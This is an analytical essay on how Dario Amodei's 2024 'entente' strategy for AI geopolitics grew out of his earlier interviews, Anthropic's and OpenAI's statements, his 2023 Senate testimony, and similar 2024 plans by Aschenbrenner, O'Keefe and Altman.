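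Amodei came closest to the later essay's argument when Wiblin asked whether it would be good for AI to arrive sooner. He said he used to argue that it would, because the world was relatively peaceful, but a year of political instability in the West had made him less sure. He wanted AGI to arrive in a stable political environment, under intelligent leaders with reasonable views, and thought it might be bad to wait too long if politics was steadily getting worse. He therefore already saw political conditions as a possible reason for speed, but the instability he described was inside Western countries, which his 2024 plan would trust with military superiority.

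In 2017, Amodei also asked Wiblin to imagine that someone built an AGI and, since it was software, made 100,000 copies. He guessed that the copies would speed up science considerably, but he thought nobody really knew, because experiments might hold them back. He discussed only what the copies might do for science and society. When he returned to the idea in his 2024 essay, he imagined millions of copies and treated them as militarily important.

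OpenAI set out its position in a Charter in April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it that month. Amodei was leading the company's safety research around that time, according to TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017). OpenAI wrote that many people inside and outside the company had given feedback on the text, but did not name its authors, so the Charter is better evidence of the views of people around Amodei than of his own.

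In the best-known passage of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it repeated that it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing. It left the promise out of its revised principles in 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

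A company can make that promise only if it cares more about AGI going well than about building it first. OpenAI did not restrict the offer to American or democratic projects, and the Charter names no country. The word "value-aligned" leaves room for such a restriction, since a reader could think that no project under an authoritarian government qualifies. Still, OpenAI committed itself to using AGI "for the benefit of all", whereas under Amodei's entente strategy the coalition would share the benefits in exchange for political support.

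### Why Anthropic wanted frontier models

OpenAI also said in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocating for safety would not be enough. Amodei had described the same idea to Wiblin as the company's general view. He said that researchers had to be at the forefront to work on safety, and that an organisation at the forefront would be better able to build safety into the final system. He and his co-founders kept this idea when they left to start Anthropic.

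Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors. Its announcement said it planned to make large AI systems more reliable, develop tools for understanding them and build human feedback into their training (Anthropic, 2021). The announcement did not mention any state, adversary or AI race. On the same day, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), in the *Financial Times*, traced the group's split from OpenAI to tension between research and commercial interests after Microsoft invested $1 billion in the lab. Amodei later recalled seeing national security implications by 2020, but they were not part of the public explanation at the time.

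The founders explained themselves at more length in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a March 2022 podcast interview for people interested in AI risk. Tegmark, who later attacked the entente strategy, had co-founded the institute. Anthropic then had about 35 staff, including a policy team of one and a half people. Its founders had made what they called a "focused research bet", which was to train large models while studying their safety, and to base every strategic decision on that aim.

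The host asked where this left Anthropic in a race towards AGI. Dario Amodei said that the company needed large models for its research but should not race ahead, build models far bigger than anyone else's or stir up excitement about them. It should work "reasonably close to state of the art", set a good example and encourage others to do the same. Daniela Amodei added that governments, universities and civil society could help calm the race. Having worked at the payments company Stripe, she was struck by how heavily the state regulated finance and how little it regulated AI.

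A year later the company gave the fullest early version of its reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay for the general public. It gave four reasons why safety research needs frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In one of them, called debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges between them, so both must argue coherently.
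- Researchers need to see how dangers and remedies change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence.

Anthropic acknowledged that this created a difficult trade-off, because building powerful models to study them could hasten the danger it feared, while holding back too far could mean learning nothing useful. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted about six months, that the company had not wanted to set off a race, and that waiting probably had real commercial consequences. Anthropic evidently saw itself in 2022 as a possible cause of a race, and its decision to wait despite those consequences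 is stronger evidence of this than a statement of principle would be.

The second half of the rationale is that a careful company can change how others behave. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said part of the plan was "paradoxically to make other organizations more like us". He called this a "race to the top". When a company near the frontier adopts a safety measure and still does well, its competitors come under pressure to match it. He had earlier told the Future of Life Institute that laws probably work best when they make established good practice mandatory, which would bind even the companies that had resisted.

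### Rival companies or rival states

All this assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. If nobody else were going to, the safest course would be not to build it. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman made the same argument before Anthropic existed, with Google as the rival, in a 2015 email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Amodei's 2024 claim that abstaining would hand AI to adversaries has the same structure. This resemblance is the best reason to think that his essay grew out of a long-held conviction.

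But the argument applies to any rival, and it supports different policies when the rival is a state. Anthropic could hope to influence OpenAI or Google because all three hire from the same pool of researchers, sell to many of the same customers and answer to the same regulators. These reasons apply only weakly to a foreign government, and American law cannot bind one. Concern about rival companies therefore leads to setting a good example and supporting regulation. To support chip denial, a person must also believe that a foreign rival will not respond to example, that its victory would be bad even if its AI were safe, and that someone can slow the rival down.

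Anthropic's founding rationale and the entente strategy also require different positions in the AI race. A company in second or third place can do safety research if its model is close to the best. OpenAI's promise went further and accepted that another project might finish first. The entente needs a clear lead, because a coalition level with its adversary has nothing to bargain with. Anthropic could have followed its founding rationale without anyone in the company deciding that the United States had to beat China.

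In 2023 the company partly extended the argument to states. *Core views* warned that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy AI systems, and that rapid progress would disrupt power structures within and between countries. It appeared five months after Washington's chip controls, but its discussion of risk and strategy did not name China or recommend that any group of countries should lead. The danger it described was that any country in a hurry might be careless. It also said that if safety proved close to impossible, the right response might be to halt AI progress while research continued. The company could hardly recommend this if it expected a rival state to press on, unless it thought the rival could be brought to stop too.

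### China in August 2023

Patel interviewed Amodei about a week after Amodei testified to the US Senate, and asked why Chinese companies had underperformed given Baidu's early work on scaling. Amodei described the Baidu laboratory as "mostly Americanized" and said that he had never gone to China. He was recalling events of eight or nine years earlier, and having just testified in Washington, he had a reason to play down his work for a Chinese company. But the laboratory was in California, and if his description is right, the job gave him little inside knowledge of how China's government thinks.

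Amodei told Patel he thought the United States was "substantially ahead" and that China was trying very hard to catch up. He said ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had been a "starting gun" for Chinese companies. When Patel asked how China thought about AGI, Amodei said he did not really know, but distrusted the comforting idea that the Communist Party would hold back for the sake of stability. He said that if Chinese leaders came to see AI as a source of national power, they would do whatever was most effective, and that could lead them towards AGI.

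These answers support opposite sides of the later argument about provocation. One suggests that China wanted AGI for national power and would pursue it whatever Americans did, while the other suggests that an American product, ChatGPT, prompted China to start.

Amodei was most definite about theft. Anthropic required two people to approve access to its model weights and told only a few employees about each of its most valuable technical secrets. Even so, he said that if a state made stealing the weights its top priority, "They would succeed." The company aimed to make an attack cost more than training an equivalent model. Chip controls make that harder, because they raise the cost of training for the targeted country and so make theft relatively more attractive. Supporters of the controls therefore have another reason to want better security at AI companies.

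Patel also asked who the "right people" to control superhuman AI would be. Amodei said that control would need some politically legitimate process involving the developers, "democratically elected authorities" and the people affected. Governments, perhaps several together, would have to be substantially involved, but he did not want simply to hand a model to the United Nations or to whoever happened to be in office. If Anthropic came to play a broad role, he would want a wider body with people from around the world. He clearly preferred democracy, but he presented it as a source of legitimate control rather than as one side in a contest.

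Two other remarks Amodei made to Patel fit poorly with the essay he published fourteen months later. He said that growing danger might lead to "unilateral or multilateral or government enforced decisions" to scale more slowly, which Anthropic would support. In the essay he wanted the coalition to scale quickly. He also said that people love to propose broad plans for governing AI, when in truth everyone was working it out as they went along. The entente strategy is a broad plan, although he presented it as a guess. He may have changed his mind, but a difference in subject could also explain both discrepancies, because he was talking to Patel about dangers from the technology itself and left most of those out of the essay.

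### How much silence can prove

The table compares these statements with the eight elements of the 2024 position.

| Date | Statement | Elements present | Mention of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Interview with Wiblin | None, though he feared misuse by a state | Only in the interviewer's question |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | None; benefits go to everyone, without conditions | None |
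| May 2021 | Anthropic's launch announcement | None | None |
| March 2022 | Future of Life Institute interview | Protecting models from theft (4), with no state named | In a list of places that had built large models |
| March 2023 | Anthropic's *Core views* | Part of the balance-of-power claim (1) | None in its account of risk and strategy |
| August 2023 | Interview with Patel | An early form of the balance-of-power claim (1); protecting weights (4) | Direct discussion |

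None of these discussions of risk and rivalry mentions denying chips to adversaries, a coalition of democracies, military superiority or a lasting advantage for democracies. The omission suggests that Amodei did not hold these ideas at the time, but only to the extent that he would have mentioned them if he had.

Suppose the evidence so far makes it equally likely that Amodei did or did not hold the full view in 2021. If he held it, he would almost certainly have left it out of a funding announcement about research, say 95 per cent of the time. If he did not, he would always have left it out. The announcement's silence therefore lowers the probability that he held the view only from 50 to 49 per cent. A direct question about arms races is a better test. If he would have avoided the subject half the time despite holding the view, silence lowers the probability from 50 to 33 per cent. These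 figures are illustrative, but they show why a few open questions provide better evidence than many research papers. The silences also can't be treated as independent evidence, because one habit, such as avoiding politics in front of researchers, could explain them all.

By this standard, the 2022 interview is the most useful of the early ones. The host asked about race dynamics and later about the role of governments. The Amodeis spoke about standards, public money for academic safety research and the value of independent organisations. Dario mentioned geopolitics once, in a list of problems to be solved before AI's economic benefits could be shared. He may have thought that talk of beating China would put off an audience worried about races, or he may not have thought in those terms yet. The exchange makes it less likely that he had a fully formed entente strategy in early 2022, but doesn't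 rule it out.

It is much weaker evidence about chip controls alone, because Washington did not restrict AI chips until seven months later. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had supported export controls "for several years", starting before DeepSeek's success. None of these early statements confirms his account, but he made most of them to people who had no say over exports. His advice to governments is a better place to look for confirmation.

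## What Amodei and Anthropic told governments before the essay

On 25 July 2023, fifteen months before he published the entente strategy, Amodei asked the US Senate to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and finished AI models "out of the hands of bad actors". He also argued that if the United States gave up AI, its adversaries would have it instead. Much of the 2024 position was therefore already public, but in 2023 Amodei wanted to give the United States time to regulate its own AI companies. He did not mention military superiority or an alliance of democracies.

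### Clark on China, September 2022

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about computing power and China on 29 September 2022, eight days before Washington restricted the sale of AI chips to China. The hearing was about American leadership in computing, so it was a good opportunity to recommend denying China those chips.

Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the senators that China and the United States were at "roughly the same point in AI development". American conference papers on AI still attracted about twice as many citations as Chinese ones, but China published over 60 per cent more AI research and filed 51 per cent of the world's AI patents. The Chinese company Huawei published its own version of GPT-3 eleven months after OpenAI described the original. Clark also thought China was far ahead in re-identification (recognising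 the same person on different security cameras), which he called a "powerful and chilling capability".

He told the committee that training one of the best models took hundreds to thousands of specialised chips running for months, but he did not suggest keeping those chips from China or propose anything else that would slow China down. He asked Congress to provide all the money promised in the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chipmaking and research, and to measure AI progress at home and abroad. He also wanted better tests for AI systems and a public computing facility for academics, the National AI Research Resource.

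Clark's silence on chip denial is more informative than its absence from Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement, because he was discussing computing and international competition with people who could change the law. It still does not prove what Amodei thought, and Clark was thanking Congress for a new law, so he had reason to keep to that law. But the testimony does not support the claim that Anthropic favoured chip denial before Washington adopted it. Clark also disclosed that an Anthropic model had drafted his conclusion and that he had made a few changes, so the line there about keeping the United States ahead may not be his wording.

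### Amodei's written statement

At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, both wanted to write binding rules for AI. Four days before the hearing, Anthropic and six other companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, but Blumenthal considered them too vague and impossible to enforce.

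In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) began by asking why he was building AI if he believed it was so dangerous. He answered that the benefits could be profound, and that the best remedies for the dangers of powerful AI often involve powerful AI, which is Anthropic's founding rationale. He also argued that relinquishing the technology in the United States would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

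That argument went further than *Core views*, which Anthropic had published four months earlier. *Core views* warned that any nation in a hurry might deploy AI carelessly. Amodei now divided nations by their values, so it mattered who built AI as well as how carefully they built it. He stated the downside of abstaining more plainly to the Senate than in the 2024 essay, where readers have to infer it.

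He then explained why AI was moving so fast. The power of an AI system, he wrote, is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. At these rates, the power of AI systems would grow about 6- to 20-fold a year.

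Amodei did not apply this formula to China, but it helps explain why he would care about chips. If a rival started level with the United States and kept up with its algorithms, but could never get more or faster chips, better algorithms would make the rival's systems 4 times as powerful after two years. American systems would be 32 to 400 times as powerful, putting them ahead by a factor of 8 to 100. Real controls are much leakier than this, and the formula measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Even so, anyone who accepts the formula will expect a country without new chips to fall behind quickly.

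Amodei sorted the dangers by how soon he expected them. Bias, misinformation and threats to privacy were already present or about to arrive, while the danger of AI escaping human control was furthest away. He focused on the next two to three years, when AI might become much better at science and engineering. He wrote that this could "change the balance of power between nations".

He gave that idea one sentence and spent far longer on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI could provide the steps in making such weapons that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. Models at the time could provide some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought that models two or three years later might well provide all of them, which would allow many more people to carry out a large attack. This was the main "grave threat"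 to national security in his testimony. It came from anyone who might misuse AI, which could include terrorists and criminals as well as governments. He did not describe armed forces with better AI overpowering those without it.

His first recommendation was that the United States "must secure the AI supply chain, in order to maintain its lead" and to keep the technology from bad actors. He listed what that chain included:

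- chipmaking equipment, such as lithography machines;
- the chips that train AI systems;
- trained AI systems, which could leave the country through "cybertheft or uncontrolled release".

The list matches the three ways Amodei thought bad actors could obtain dangerous AI. They could build it from scratch if they had the chips, steal it from a company's servers, or adapt a powerful, openly released model. He therefore treated denying them chips and protecting model weights as parts of one policy, since either would be much less useful without the other. He also wanted the law to impose strict cybersecurity standards on companies like his own.

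Amodei did not use the term "export controls" or name a country that the United States should refuse to sell to. He wrote only that "a number of governments" had taken steps to secure the chain. He probably meant the US rules of October 2022 and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment that Japan and the Netherlands had since announced. Fox News understood him this way and reported that he wanted limits on exports of equipment that helps people develop AI. This part of the recommendation makes sense only against states, even though "bad actors" is vaguer than "adversaries" and could cover a terrorist group. Terrorists don't buy lithography machines, which cost many millions of dollars and need a whole industry around them.

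### Breathing room

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wanted a lead so that democracies could build military superiority and bargain from strength. He had given the Senate a different reason, which connected his first recommendation to his second.

The second was compulsory testing and auditing. Developers would test new models for dangerous abilities at regular points during training, and again before release. A model that did not meet the standard could not go on sale. Amodei compared this to how governments regulate cars and aeroplanes. Because researchers did not yet know how to test AI reliably, he also asked for public money to develop the tests, preferably through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency.

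He acknowledged "a real possibility" that strict standards would slow AI development substantially, because even careful companies found AI systems hard to control, and said that this "may be a necessary outcome". But he hoped that companies would compete to be the first to meet the standards, and that progress might then not slow at all.

Amodei argued that supply-chain policy would give America "enough breathing room" to regulate its own companies strictly and still stay ahead. He was answering the familiar objection that a rival without such rules would overtake the country.

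Suppose, for example, that American companies are twelve months ahead and the new rules halve their speed, so that they make six months' progress in a year. If the rival carries on as before, the lead shrinks by six months a year and is gone after two years, just when Amodei expected the worst dangers. If chip denial slows the rival by a quarter, the lead lasts four years. If it halves the rival's speed, the lead stays at twelve months for as long as both policies continue. American companies can therefore slow down without losing their lead only if the controls slow the rival by at least as much.

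This is a better argument for chip denial than the one in the essay, at least for readers mainly worried about losing control of AI. Tegmark's objection to the entente is that both sides will cut corners in a race. In 2023 Amodei proposed using part of the American lead to avoid cutting corners, and he accepted that this could slow progress.

It has two serious weaknesses. First, a government denied chips has no reason to believe that its rival will use the time for safety tests, so the security dilemma remains. Second, the two policies are separate, so Congress could support chip controls, which hurt a foreign rival, without passing testing rules, which would hurt American companies. Washington tightened the chip controls that October, but when Amodei published his essay a year later, Congress had still not required safety tests, so nobody had to use the extra time for the purpose he had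 given.

### Hawley's questions about China

Amodei did not name China in his written statement or aloud at the hearing. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, includes several exchanges in which he had an obvious opportunity to do so.

In his opening remarks he summarised the written statement with some small changes. He left out the balance of power and the argument about what would happen if America gave up AI. He also said that supply-chain policy would give America breathing room without ceding its lead "to adversaries", two words that are not in the written version.

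Hawley later returned to the supply chain and asked where most AI chips were made. Amodei mentioned TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States. Hawley then asked whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei replied that he did not have "a huge amount of knowledge" on the subject and suggested thinking "in the other direction", about whether products of the American supply chain were ending up in places "we don't want them to be". Export controls follow the same logic, but his example was stolen AI models, which a "state actor or criminal or rogue organization" might use irresponsibly, and he did not return to chips.

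Hawley tried again, asking what would happen to AI production if the "Communist government of Beijing" successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei said that he was not an economist, but that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan and the island was a "hot spot" that should concern everyone. Hawley then called for "strategic decoupling" from China at every possible point in the supply chain. Amodei did not comment on decoupling, but said that the United States was moving some chip production home far too slowly, since new plants might take five to seven years and he expected "very scary applications" of AI in two or three. He called faster construction "absolutely essential".

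Blumenthal then asked the witnesses who was closest to the United States in AI, and whether it was China. Russell and Bengio answered, but Amodei did not. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories a month earlier, thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat. He said Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems" that were much worse than the American originals. But he added that the Chinese government openly intended to lead the world in AI and was probably investing more public money than the United States. At an award ceremony for China's top 50 AI start-ups, he had found that about 40 of them sold mainly to state security.

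Russell's account complicates Amodei's claim about abstaining. If Chinese companies were copying American ones, an American halt would have left them less to copy and might have slowed both countries. Amodei could reply that China had the money and ambition to continue alone. In that case, abstaining would eventually have given China the lead, but not as "simply" as he had told the senators.

Bengio, not Amodei, raised the idea of acting through a group of allies at the hearing. He wanted the United States to work with its allies on defences against AI that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands, and suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He thought several countries should take part in case one of them stopped being democratic. He did not ask the coalition to outmatch anyone, and he also wanted to agree basic safety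 rules with China, as the "first interlocutor". Amodei did not take up the suggestion. He may have remembered it when he wrote about a coalition fifteen months later, but there is no evidence that he did.

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do immediately. Amodei chose domestic rules on testing and auditing, and urged the senators to have them in place by 2025 or 2026. Without testing, he said, "we're blind". He did not mention the supply chain, although chip denial had come first in his written list.

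### The oath and the audience

All three witnesses testified under oath. The official record omits the wording, but *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes Blumenthal asking them to swear to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution, which lends some weight to Amodei's factual claims, such as that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological risks and had briefed government officials on the results.

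The oath gives much less assurance about his opinions, because nobody could prosecute Amodei for recommending a policy he only half believed in or for making a forecast that turned out wrong. He also didn't have to volunteer every view he held. The testimony's firm date is more valuable, because he cannot have adjusted what he said later to fit the essay, whereas his campaigning in 2025 might have affected his recollections from that year.

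Amodei may also have shaped his argument to suit lawmakers. Axios (2023) saw his selection as a sign that they wanted to proceed with caution without hampering innovation. The breathing-room argument met both aims because it combined strict rules with continued American leadership. A company that mainly wanted testing rules could have added chip denial to make them easier to accept. Amodei's phrase about maintaining the American lead also resembled Sullivan's language from the previous September, so he was telling officials something the government already believed.

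But if Amodei was tailoring his testimony to the senators, he missed an easy way to please Hawley, who raised China repeatedly and clearly wanted a witness to agree that it was a danger. Amodei talked instead about bottlenecks, theft and construction times. He did have views about China in the summer of 2023. About a week later, he discussed the country's ambitions on Patel's podcast more directly than he had before the Senate.

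Officials heard less about the Chinese threat than AI enthusiasts did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the charge of adaptation were true. Amodei may have been reluctant to discuss trade and military questions, which he told Hawley he did not know well. He may also have wanted to keep a hearing about safety rules from becoming an argument about China. His failure to name China at the hearing is therefore poor evidence that he was not thinking about it.

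Commercial interest is harder to rule out as a motive. Hawley mentioned a shortage of the chips that train AI, and fewer exports to China could have left more for American buyers. A secure supply of chips mattered a great deal to Anthropic. Amodei told Hawley that its relationship with Google, which owned roughly 10 per cent of the company, was mainly about hardware and came with a commitment to spend money on Google's computing services. Compulsory testing, stricter cybersecurity and a possible slowdown would have cost Anthropic money, although they might have cost less careful competitors more. Overall, his recommendations did not obviously favour Anthropic, but they would not have ruined it.

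### Clark's testimony in 2024

Anthropic continued to speak to Congress in the months before the essay. In January 2024 Clark told Axios (2024) that the company wanted to be "quite honest brokers" who passed information to lawmakers. A company with interests in Washington would want lawmakers to see it that way, so his description is weak evidence, and what he told them is more informative.

Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the House science committee on 6 February that training a frontier model had cost $1 million to $5 million in 2020 and $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023. He thought the cost could reach $1 billion towards the end of 2025 or later. To show how strategic computing power had become, he mentioned a technology company that expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, worth about $10.5 billion at retail prices.

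Clark used these figures to argue that universities could no longer afford to study the most advanced AI, and that the government should pay for a shared computing facility. He was worried about the imbalance between American companies and American universities. He wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI, but he did not mention China or limits on exports, though the same figures could have been used to argue for restricting a rival's access to chips.

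The subject of the hearing explains much of this. The committee had asked how federal science agencies could use AI, and export rules were outside that question. Clark had discussed China at length in 2022, when the subject was international competition. In June 2025, before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark (2025) urged Congress to strengthen export controls on computing power and restrict exports of certain model weights. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) had called such controls essential for national security. Anthropic had become much more explicit by then, but part of the contrast with February 2024 comes from the difference in committees.

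Officials also heard from Anthropic in private. In his 2023 statement, Amodei offered senators a more detailed briefing on biological risks and said the company had shared its views on cybersecurity with the government. He or his colleagues may have been more direct about China in such meetings.

### The 2023 testimony and the 2024 essay compared

The table sets Amodei's testimony, written and spoken, against the eight elements of the later position.

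| Element | July 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI decides the balance of power | Partly present: AI "could" change the balance within two to three years | A lead brings military superiority |
| 2. Abstaining hands AI to adversaries | Present, and explicit | Implied |
| 3. Deny chips and equipment | Present, as part of the first recommendation | Present |
| 4. Protect model weights | Present, and explicit | Not mentioned |
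| 5. Form a democratic coalition | Absent; he spoke of America's lead | Present |
| 6. Seek military superiority | Absent | Present |
| 7. Offer benefits for joining | Absent | Present |
| 8. Aim at a lasting democratic advantage | Absent; he wanted the US to "maintain its lead" | Present |

By July 2023, Amodei had publicly stated why America should not give up AI and what it should keep from others. He had not said what a group of democracies should do with an advantage in AI. He was clearer on two points in 2023 than in the essay, so he must have adopted them earlier.

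In March 2025, Amodei said he had supported export controls for several years, since before DeepSeek's success. His July 2023 testimony confirms that he supported them before DeepSeek's success, but it predates the claim by only twenty months. It also came nine months after the first controls on AI chips, so it doesn't show that he reached the view before the US government did.

Amodei might have left out military superiority and an offer of benefits to other countries even if he already favoured them, because a subcommittee on privacy and technology had no responsibility for military strategy. His silence about a coalition is more surprising. The United States needed the Netherlands' help to keep advanced lithography machines from China, and Bengio had just told the senators to work with allies. Amodei still described the policy as a way to protect the American lead. This suggests that he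 had not yet made the alliance central to his thinking, though one hearing is not enough evidence to be sure.

Amodei told the Senate that a substantial slowdown might be necessary, and he presented the lead as time for regulation. In the essay, he asked the coalition to scale quickly and presented the lead as a source of power over adversaries. He may have changed his mind, but he was also answering different questions, since the senators wanted to know how to make AI safe and he set that problem aside in the essay. He linked chip controls to a slowdown again in 2026, so he may never have given up the earlier argument.

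A lead meant to provide breathing room needs to last only until safety tests work and companies have to pass them. The entente strategy needs a lead that lasts until the adversaries decide to stop competing, which depends on them as much as on the coalition.

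## What changed during 2024

In July 2023 Amodei asked the Senate to protect America's chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models. Fifteen months later he added a coalition of democracies, military superiority, an offer of shared benefits and a lasting democratic advantage. If these additions reflect a change of mind, the cause should lie in those months. By October 2024 powerful AI seemed closer, Chinese developers had improved, the chip controls had visible gaps, and other people had published very similar plans.

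### Timelines, Chinese models and gaps in the controls

Amodei's dates hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but he came to expect much more capable AI. In July 2023 he worried about the next two to three years, which ran to the middle of 2026, and in October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". He had warned the senators about models that could supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. In the essay, he described AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks. A workforce of that quality is a reason to think about armies, and not only about the testing and security needed to keep models from helping terrorists. These higher expectations could explain why military superiority first appears in 2024.

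Other people's forecasts were also becoming bolder. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI's team for controlling AI more capable than people, Superalignment, published *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Kannegieter (2024) objected that August that his case rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Amodei did not defend his date in his own essay, saying the question deserved a separate one, so the text doesn't show whether he had recently moved his estimate earlier.

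Chinese progress matches the timing of Amodei's essay less well. In June, Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese language models were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, and that one of them had copied the design of Meta's Llama 2, changing only a few lines of code. By December, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) were warning Americans in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* not to be complacent, because the best model with openly available weights might now be Chinese. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent described in a paper that November, and they also praised Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1. Of the three, only Qwen 2.5 was out when Amodei published his essay, so he had much less reason for alarm than a reader in December.

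The gaps in the chip controls became easier to see. Aschenbrenner reported that China could now make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's version gave a half to a third as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip, and he thought China could afford the extra expense. China could also get around the controls by using openly released American models, and Zelikow and colleagues noted that the Chinese army was using Llama 3. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) described a dispute within the Biden administration over chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, where Microsoft had a $1.5 billion deal with the datacentre company G42.

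Amodei mentioned none of these gaps, although someone who noticed them might well conclude that Washington needed a coalition to close them. He also left open whether a friendly autocracy could join, a question that officials were then having to answer about the Emirates.

### Similar plans, June to December

New writing by other people is a more likely source of the ideas Amodei added, because some of it contains them. Aschenbrenner published his 165-page series on 4 June 2024. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress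 into less than a decade, roughly the acceleration that Amodei later forecast for biology.

Aschenbrenner set out most of Amodei's strategy four months before Amodei did. He concluded that an alliance of democracies needed a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits, and they would accept because they had no hope of catching up. He cited nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent.

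But the two men wanted the lead for different purposes. Aschenbrenner wanted the option to "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months at a critical point to make sure an AI system was safe. Amodei had made a similar case to the Senate in 2023 but left it out of his essay. Aschenbrenner would also guarantee China that the alliance would not interfere in its affairs, whereas Amodei hoped to give every citizen of a dictatorship an AI political organiser that the government could not block. In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner explained that he expected the US government to take charge and the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, while Amodei wanted companies and governments to cooperate.

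Amodei and Aschenbrenner also ranked the threats differently. Aschenbrenner admired the chip controls but thought China could probably build enough computing power anyway, so he worried most about spies stealing algorithms and model weights from American laboratories. He also warned that a losing side might try to sabotage the winner's datacentres. Amodei wrote about chips but did not discuss weights or sabotage, so if he was working from Aschenbrenner's text, he left out the parts that Aschenbrenner considered most urgent.

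The offer to share benefits more closely matches *Chips for Peace*, a 10 July proposal by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who had also worked at OpenAI. The title comes from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, which Amodei would also use as a comparison in October. *Chips for Peace* proposed a group, with the United States and its democratic allies at its core, whose members would regulate dangerous AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries. The members would use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

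Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would earn their share of the benefits by accepting safety rules, while Amodei asked for support in promoting democracy. O'Keefe did not propose military superiority, and he left open whether autocracies could join, noting that China had shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. He also raised a problem that Amodei did not address, which is that a country might accept chips or model weights as its share and then leave the agreement and keep them.

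Sam Altman brought the argument to a much larger audience on 25 July, in a *Washington Post* article on who would control the future of AI. The day before, he had called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" in an interview with Axios (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). In a passage reproduced by OODA Loop (2024), he predicted that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, and would spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. Amodei gave similar reasons for fearing such a lead.

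Altman's remedies were more commercial. The extracts in Lockwood's *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one* include better security at AI companies, public-private investment in infrastructure and a clear policy on commercial diplomacy. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called the argument "not new", though the proposals were more detailed than before, and detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman's article may also have given Anthropic a business reason to speak up, since its main competitor was now telling Washington how democracies should lead in AI, but nothing Amodei wrote shows he was responding to it.

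The table compares the four additions in these texts and in the December paper by Zelikow and colleagues.

| Date in 2024 | Text | Democratic coalition | Military superiority | Benefits for joining | Lasting democratic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Situational Awareness | Yes | Yes | Yes, for rivals once they are clearly losing | Partly; a stable order under American leadership |
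| 10 July | O'Keefe | Yes, as the core of a wider group | No | Yes, in return for safety rules | No |
| 25 July | Altman's article | Yes | Not among his main proposals | Partly; wider access to AI | Democratic AI should prevail |
| 11 October | Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes, in return for political support | Yes |
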